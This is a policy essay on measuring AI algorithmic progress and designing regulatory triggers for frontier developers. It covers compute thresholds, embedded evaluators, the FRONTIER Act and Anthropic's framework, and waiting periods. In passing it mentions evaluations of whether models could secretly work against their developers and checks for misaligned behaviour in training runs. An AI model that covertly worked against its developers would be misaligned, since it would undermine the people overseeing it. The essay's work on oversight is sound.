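This leaves a large gap in compute between the test and the real model. If a new method's advantage grew with scale as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, it would be about 19 times as large at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP as at 10²². Few methods are likely to depend on scale that strongly, and some lose their advantage in larger runs, but a small comparison can't show how a new method's advantage will change with scale. Supervisors should therefore extrapolate from the sizes they tested and compare the forecast with the loss of the developer's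 actual large model.

Reinforcement learning methods are harder to compare this way. A small model may solve so few of the practice problems that it learns little from them, even if the same method works well on a large model. The supervisors could instead apply the old and new methods to copies of the same large base model, without repeating the pre-training. They would then need access to the parameter files, which developers protect more closely than almost anything else.

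Researchers already run an open version of this test in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Because entrants publish their code, others can re-run it and see which changes helped. METR used the competition in April 2026 as evidence on progress in AI research. The speedrun measures running time instead of FLOP, and its models are tiny, so its results don't apply directly to the largest models. But it shows that people can verify an efficiency gain in detail when the training recipe is public.

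### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can examine its unreleased models and failed experiments, and talk to the people who know which changes mattered. In September 2026, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared the arrangement to bank supervisors working alongside a bank's staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access.

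The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News (*Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*). Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company can ask it to remove certain kinds of information. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates but gets free use of their models, according to Scripps News (*Anthropic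 is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing what happens inside the models during training. Zvi argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise because the projects are short, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and they can talk only to certain staff.

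None of the four OpenAI agreements covers how fast the company's methods are improving. Amodei's September description of the evaluators' job includes checking whether the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents and assessing alignment, but it does not mention the pace of improvement either. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* was also proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Enforcing such a limit would require someone to measure the pace of research, so a law that relies on embedded evaluators should explicitly give them that task.

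METR's earlier investigation at Anthropic gives some idea of what embedded evaluators could find. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and covered training data, compute, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes it as separate from the embedded evaluator programme, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR thought the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, again with a lot of uncertainty.

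METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If so, the improvement in Anthropic's methods must have sped up by more than its overall progress did. Suppose training compute kept growing 4× a year and methods had previously improved 6× a year. Under the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 1.9-fold rise in the overall pace would require methods to improve about 2.6 times as fast as before. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup would require methods to improve 1.5 to 4.5 times as fast.

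These results are mostly above the range of 1 to 2 suggested by Anthropic's index of automated research. They depend on assumed growth rates and an imperfect benchmark index, but they make the fourfold speed-up suggested earlier for testing rules look less extreme.

Embedded evaluators also have limited time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. To measure the pace of research, they could concentrate on a few figures, such as the loss and compute of each large run, but they could not check every experiment behind those figures.

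### Trade secrets

A developer's methods are among its most valuable secrets, and publishing them would help competitors make faster progress. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what caused the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Infobae reports that METR itself thinks readers have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

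The later agreement between METR and Anthropic leaves part of this problem unsolved. Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Some important algorithmic gains are changes in architecture, so evaluators may see a gain but be unable to describe it. METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

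Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish something it learns in a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This restriction could matter for checking algorithmic progress, because researchers may know from experience which change produced a gain without having run a separate experiment to prove it.

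A testing rule doesn't require the public to know how a method works. Evaluators could publish a range for the efficiency gain, the size of the test runs and how confident they are, and give the detailed evidence only to the regulator. Competitors would learn the size of the company's lead but not the method behind it. OpenAI judged a similar disclosure worthwhile when it published its perplexity scores.

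Evaluators then have to protect secrets too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers searched its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Keeping the evidence on the developer's computers, for example by having evaluators use company laptops, reduces the risk of theft from evaluators but gives the developer more control over what they can take away.

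### What research on international agreements adds

Countries that do not trust each other would face a harder version of the same problem. Scher and Thiergart consider how one country could verify where another's AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether the results of a model evaluation are genuine. They give no method for directly measuring the efficiency of another country's algorithms, and they list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties for verification. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo gives the example of proving that certain chips only run models and do not train them, which is also a claim about how compute is used.

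Inspectors could still measure algorithmic progress indirectly, using verified compute and verified evaluations. If they know how much compute a model took and can test the real model, they can estimate its efficiency as an outside observer would, without having to guess the compute. The two standard ways of counting compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, much less than a factor of 3. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from converting test scores into equivalent compute.

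Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could test a model without seeing its parameters. A protected area of the chip would run only code both sides had approved, and would confirm that the model was the one the developer had trained or was using. They warn that current chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state. Most of the other technical methods in their study also need years of development, although physical inspections can often take their place.

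A regulator can check companies in its own country more easily than foreign ones, because it can demand documents, enter buildings and punish false statements. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for many kinds of claim, and these are among the few methods that could uncover a new algorithm directly. Barnett suggests that governments could enforce limits on research by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which is practical because only a fairly small number of people can advance the frontier.

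Evaluators will learn less from interviewing a developer's staff as AI systems do more of the research. A researcher may not know which of thousands of automated experiments led to an improvement, or why it works. To apply a testing rule, evaluators would then need the AI agents' logs as well as the interviews.

| Method | Access needed | What it shows | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from released models | None | Rough efficiency of methods across the industry | Training compute often unknown; unreleased models missing |
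| Required reports and shared metrics | Figures supplied by the developer | Extent of automation; trends in loss and test scores | Weak surveys; scores hard to compare or convert into compute |
| Records of how compute is divided | Job logs, with an outside auditor | Compute spent on research; jobs started by AI agents | Research output not measured; some jobs in the wrong category |
| Supervised comparison of recipes | Code, data, settings and chips | Efficiency gain at the sizes tested | Gain may differ in much larger runs |
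| Embedded evaluators | Staff, internal records and unreleased models | Pace of progress and its likely causes | Few evaluators; uncertain judgements; evidence removed before publication |

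## Combining triggers in one rule and keeping it current

Each trigger described so far misses some models that another would catch, so several recent proposals combine them. How lawmakers join two conditions matters as much as the thresholds they set. A law that covers only developers with both a large training run and high revenue leaves out anyone who falls short on either, while a law that requires just one of the two covers more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones.

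### Compute, revenue and spending

Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, recommends that US federal law cover developers for which

C > 10²⁵ FLOP and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion)

Here C is the compute used to train the developer's models, R is its annual revenue from AI, and S is its annual spending on AI research and development.

The compute condition mostly separates companies that train large models from those that only build products with other companies' models. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, less than 1% of the spending threshold. Whether the law applies to a company that trains its own large models will therefore usually depend on its revenue or spending.

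The framework uses compute to select developers, not individual models. At least every six months, a covered developer must publish a risk report on all the models it offers to others and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The report must include the developer's next model even if that model takes only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A second duty depends on capability. The developer must publish a system card when it releases a model that is "materially more capable" than its earlier ones in any of four risk areas (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research), or a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. The framework doesn't define "materially", so the developer has as much discretion as under Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic also concedes that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that it may then make sense to use a capability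 threshold to decide which developers the framework should cover.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has three tiers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

| Tier | Compute | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
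| Frontier developer | A model above 10²⁶ operations | No minimum | Report on each new or substantially modified model, due by release; incident reports |
| Large | Same | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, summary of internal-use risks every three months |
| Very large | Same | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with reports at least every six months |

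Like the California and New York laws, the bill ties its duties to models above the compute threshold, so a leading developer could omit from its reports a better model that falls just below the threshold. Anthropic's framework would include that model.

According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Illinois's SB 315 has the same transparency requirements as the California and New York laws, applies only to the very largest developers, and adds outside audits of whether they follow their own safety policies. An auditor can find that a developer skipped a test it had promised, but the developer still decides which tests to include in its policy.

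The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also leaves the schedule largely to developers. They decide when to run lighter evaluations during a model's life, for example after a certain time, a certain amount of training compute or a stage of development. A developer can choose a schedule that suits its methods, but it can also space the evaluations too far apart.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing outside verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers may report more often than every six months if the risks are changing quickly, and the government must revoke their licence if new technology makes their methods obsolete. This flexibility helps with assessing the leading developers, but it doesn't help find dangerous models at other developers, because only very large ones have to hire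 a verifier.

### What entity-based triggers catch and miss

The case for triggers based on revenue and spending is that neither falls when a developer finds a better algorithm. A leading developer that cuts its next training run from 4 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP still has much the same budget. Research spending also includes things that a compute count leaves out, such as experiments and the chips that run automated AI researchers. Accountants already audit company finances, so a regulator doesn't need a new way to check them.

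An entity-based condition also makes a low compute threshold less burdensome. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP alone would cover a great many small developers. Combined with Anthropic's revenue and spending conditions, it would add only companies that are already large. Those companies would have to become a hundred times more efficient to train a dangerous model below this threshold than below one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

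Anthropic's formula misses efficient followers. A company that spends $100 million a year and trains a model on 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP meets none of the formula's conditions, even if its model matches what the leaders had two years earlier. Lowering the compute threshold would not bring the company under the rule, because it would still not meet the revenue and spending conditions.

Spending thresholds go out of date for the same reason as compute thresholds. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a developer can do with $10 million of computation what used to take $100 million. Anthropic would adjust its revenue threshold for inflation, but not for efficiency.

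Joining the revenue and spending thresholds with "or" is safer than joining them with "and" if a rule is meant to cover companies that keep their models to themselves. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion of investors' money a year, trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and sells nothing. It would not reach the FRONTIER Act's large tier, which requires more than $50 million in revenue. It would still be a frontier developer, but reports on individual models are due only when it makes a model available to others. Until then, it would have to give the government little except reports of serious incidents. Anthropic's framework would cover the same laboratory because of its research spending alone.

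### Assessments before use, and waiting periods

Reports due on release or every six months can come too late if a developer immediately uses each new model to help develop the next. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined legislation that would act earlier. He wants companies to slow down enough to manage the risks, but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

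Under his proposal, a company would complete a risk assessment each time it started training a new frontier model and again when it started using the model internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would also test frontier models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A waiting period would limit how quickly AI systems could improve their successors. For the first 60 to 90 days, a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

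These duties begin at different events from those in the other proposals:

| Event | Duty that follows | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training of a new frontier model starts | Risk assessment by the company | Amodei |
| Internal use of the model starts | Another risk assessment | Amodei |
| A significantly more capable model exists | Wait of 60 to 90 days before it helps improve later models | Amodei |
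| A developer releases a new model | Public report on the model | FRONTIER Act |
| A developer releases a materially more capable model | System card with test results | Anthropic |
| Three months pass | Summary of internal-use risks, from large developers | FRONTIER Act |
| Six months pass | Risk report; outside assessment of very large developers | Anthropic; FRONTIER Act |

An assessment at the start of training has to rely on forecasts, such as those based on effective compute. The developer could then replace these forecasts with test results before anyone uses the model internally.

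*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes the waiting period as the time between developing a model and using it for AI research, but the passage that proposes it does not specify which event starts it. A law would have to. If the period started at the end of pre-training, a developer could spend all of it on reinforcement learning and then use a much better model the day it ended. If it started when the developer fixed the version it meant to use, any significantly better version would need its own wait. The second option is stricter, but it suits testing because evaluators also need a fixed version.

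"Significantly greater" needs a definition too. If a developer compared each version with the one just before it, a series of small improvements might never require a wait. The developer should instead compare each version with the last model that completed a wait.

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, welcomes the waiting period but thinks it is much too short. The project's model estimates how long different measures would delay the arrival of AI systems that fully automate AI research and of systems that can do nearly all white-collar work.

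| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is adopting as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait are medians of very wide ranges. They assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic is also delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while its other research continues. By the model's estimate, this will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

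Lifland's larger disagreement is about time: he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. For the domestic rules, he would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than block models that pass a capability threshold without better safeguards.

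A waiting period can be long enough for testing even if it is too short to slow AI progress much. Anthropic's earlier policy aimed for a full assessment and decision in about a month, which fits easily into a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one. The 60-day wait is adequate for now if its purpose is to let evaluators finish before a model starts improving its successors. Lifland's criticism is much stronger if the purpose is to give safety research time to catch up.

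The risk assessments may be easier to evade. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports requiring them but doubts that lawmakers could specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its real policy. Government testing would help, because a company would find it harder to change a test score than to dispute its meaning.

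### Whether 10²⁵ FLOP burdens small developers

Anthropic has also turned its framework into a draft bill. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had pitched the draft to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The best-known objection to the bill's compute threshold came the next day from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

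Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) summarises his argument. He says leading models now use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about a hundred times the proposed threshold, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also reach much weaker ones. He adds that large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones, and that the rules could protect the large ones from competition.

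If the bill contains the revenue and spending conditions, they resolve most of this objection. A startup could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and have no duties until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Companies of that size can pay for evaluations. EconoTimes' account of Sacks's remarks does not mention these conditions.

The bill probably contains these conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes them to the June framework but does not confirm that the draft repeats them. However, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", as quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

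Sacks has a better case about the future, which may be why he wrote "eventually". As AI revenue grows and large training runs become common, more companies will meet both conditions. The rule would still cover far less than most of Silicon Valley, because many companies with high AI revenue don't train large models of their own. But the growing number of covered companies is a good reason to review the revenue and spending thresholds as well as the compute threshold.

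The hundredfold gap that Sacks objects to is also the threshold's safety margin. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold each year, Scher's median estimate, followers could match a 10²⁷ FLOP model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 20 months. They could match it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, after only ten months. Moving the threshold closer to the frontier would spare more small developers, but it would also let followers match frontier models without reaching the threshold sooner after those models appear.

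In September, Sacks had already told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that they need evaluators "to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier", in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Whether he is right depends on the kind of harm. If only the best model in the world can cause it, competitors behind the frontier don't matter much. But if the harm depends on a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, those competitors will reach that level later with far less compute. The main weakness of Anthropic's revenue and spending conditions is that they exempt the smaller of these competitors, though this exemption is also how they satisfy Sacks.

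### Changing the threshold

Lawmakers can change a threshold themselves, but they often do so slowly. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect nine months after the governor signed it. If the compute needed for a capability falls 10× a year, it falls nearly sixfold in those nine months. Congress had not passed a federal AI law when CNA reported on Anthropic's draft in October. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions another draft, by senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

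Letting a regulator change the threshold is usually faster, but the regulator may be allowed to move it in only one direction. The EU can raise or lower its threshold, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible Commerce Department official may only raise the threshold. Under the same section, the official must set it where it covers the models that pose catastrophic risk, and must take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. More efficient algorithms are mainly a reason to lower the threshold, which the official could not do. The same restriction applies to the Act's revenue and spending thresholds.

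Allowing only increases in the threshold protects small developers from a regulator that wants to extend its reach. But if dangerous models appeared below 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

States might not be able to step in either. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. A state probably could not require reports on smaller models. Amodei argues in his November essay that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

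Anthropic's draft bill could be harder still to keep current. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who describes rulemaking as "very strong in FRONTIER, almost nonexistent in Anthropic's bill". Bullock sees a possible justification for limiting it, since an administration hostile to a particular AI company could abuse broad powers. A power only to raise or lower the threshold, with published reasons and court review, would be harder to abuse than a general power to write rules.

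Scheduled reviews make a regulator less likely to forget about the threshold. Anthropic's framework calls for a review at least once a year. The FRONTIER Act requires one at least every two years, and any change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, so an outdated threshold could stay in force for about two and a half years. Even if the official could lower the threshold, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 16-fold in that time if algorithmic progress were 3× a year, and more than 300-fold if it were 10× a year. With an annual review and the same 180-day delay, the compute needed would fall about 5-fold and 32-fold, respectively.

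Lawmakers could reduce the delay by writing a default into the law, such as a threshold that falls by a set factor every year unless the regulator publishes reasons for a different change. The factor would be a rough estimate of algorithmic progress, but using it would usually be more accurate than leaving the threshold unchanged.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A regulator that lowers a fixed threshold has to oversee more models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models will exceed different compute thresholds. They projected the total compute used for AI, with a median growth of 4.1× a year, and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

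| Threshold | Released models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 (45 to 148) |

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore about double the number of models covered in 2028. The true increase is probably larger, because the underlying database includes only notable models and misses more models far below the frontier. The forecasts also leave out modified versions of existing models, which could add to the total. But they include models that developers release only where the law doesn't apply.

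The extra 84 models would include any efficient followers that used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, but probably many more harmless models. If two of the 84 had a dangerous skill, the regulator would have to check 42 models for each dangerous one it found. Running full evaluations on all of them would be wasteful, but running a screening test that takes a few days would be reasonable. A low threshold therefore works best if crossing it only requires the developer to notify the regulator and run a screening test.

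Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models each year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. A regulator could use forecasts like these to plan its staffing. It could also publish an updated threshold each year so that developers know it in advance.

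But a relative threshold usually rises over time, and catching efficient models requires it to fall. Suppose the largest run uses 10²⁷ FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs grow 4× a year, the threshold rises to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. If methods also become 10× more efficient each year, a capability that first needed 10²⁷ FLOP will then need only 10²⁵. A model with that capability would use 160 times less training compute than the threshold.

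Such a threshold is useful for watching whoever is most advanced, but it is a poor way to find every model with a fixed dangerous skill. The two aims can have separate thresholds: a relative one for the heaviest duties, such as evaluation by outside experts, and a low fixed one for notification and screening.

### Four cases

The differences between the triggers are easiest to see in particular cases. In the table below, the largest training run so far used 10²⁷ FLOP, and each developer is in one of these situations:

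- An efficient follower spends $100 million a year and trains a model on 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has a dangerous skill that a leader's model reached about two years earlier.
- A leader trains a new model on the same 10²⁷ FLOP as its last one, with algorithms eight times as efficient.
- A leader improves an existing 10²⁷ FLOP model with reinforcement learning and better tools, which adds 5% to its training compute.
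- A small firm uses outdated methods to train a weak model on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The first three models should get a full evaluation, while the fourth needs a screening test at most.

| Trigger | Efficient follower | Leader with 8x better algorithms | Leader improving an existing model | Small firm with a weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Does not fire | Fires for the new model | Does not fire again | Fires |
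| One tenth of the largest run | Does not fire | Fires for the new model | Does not fire again | Does not fire |
| 4x raw compute since the last test | No earlier test | Does not fire (1x) | Does not fire (1.05x) | No earlier test |
| 4x effective compute since the last test | No earlier test | Fires (8x) | Fires only if the measure includes later gains and they reach 4x | No earlier test |
| Score on a screening test | Fires, if the firm has to run the test | Fires if a relevant skill improves enough | Fires if a relevant skill improves enough | Does not fire |
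| Revenue or research spending | Does not fire | Covers the developer, but sets no test date | Covers the developer, but sets no test date | Does not fire |
| Six months since the last test | No earlier test | Fires within six months | Fires within six months | No earlier test |
| Start of internal use | Fires only if the law counts it as a frontier model | Fires before use | Fires only if the law counts it as a new model | Fires only if the law counts it as a frontier model |
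| Anthropic's framework | Does not apply | System card on release, and the next risk report | Next risk report, or a system card if materially more capable | Does not apply |
| FRONTIER Act | Does not apply | Report on release, and outside assessment if very large | Report if the change is "substantial", and outside assessment if very large | Does not apply |

The third case depends heavily on the definition of "substantial modification." The FRONTIER Act describes it as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a new feature or releasing the parameters. A developer that puts improved parameters behind an unchanged product could argue that the deployment has not changed. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the law passed to set criteria. Those criteria should count any large gain on a dangerous-capability test as a substantial modification.

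For developers that the law already covers, the triggers work best if any one of them is enough to require a new evaluation. Effective compute catches new models with better algorithms, a screening test catches improved older models, and the six-month limit covers gains that neither measure detects. The added cost is modest because one evaluation resets all the triggers. The rule should also require an assessment before internal use, since a model can speed up research well before six months have passed.

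The efficient follower is a harder problem because, in this example, only the screening test identifies it, and neither Anthropic's framework nor the FRONTIER Act would require the company to run one. A notification threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP without any revenue or spending condition would require the test, but it would also mean screening many models like the small firm's.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU's threshold as having systemic risk. A regulator with that power could test notable new models after release and require a full evaluation of any that scored unexpectedly well. It could do this without waiting for a new threshold, but only for models it could find and test. If the developer had published the model's parameters, the evaluation would also come too late to keep the model from anyone who had already downloaded it.
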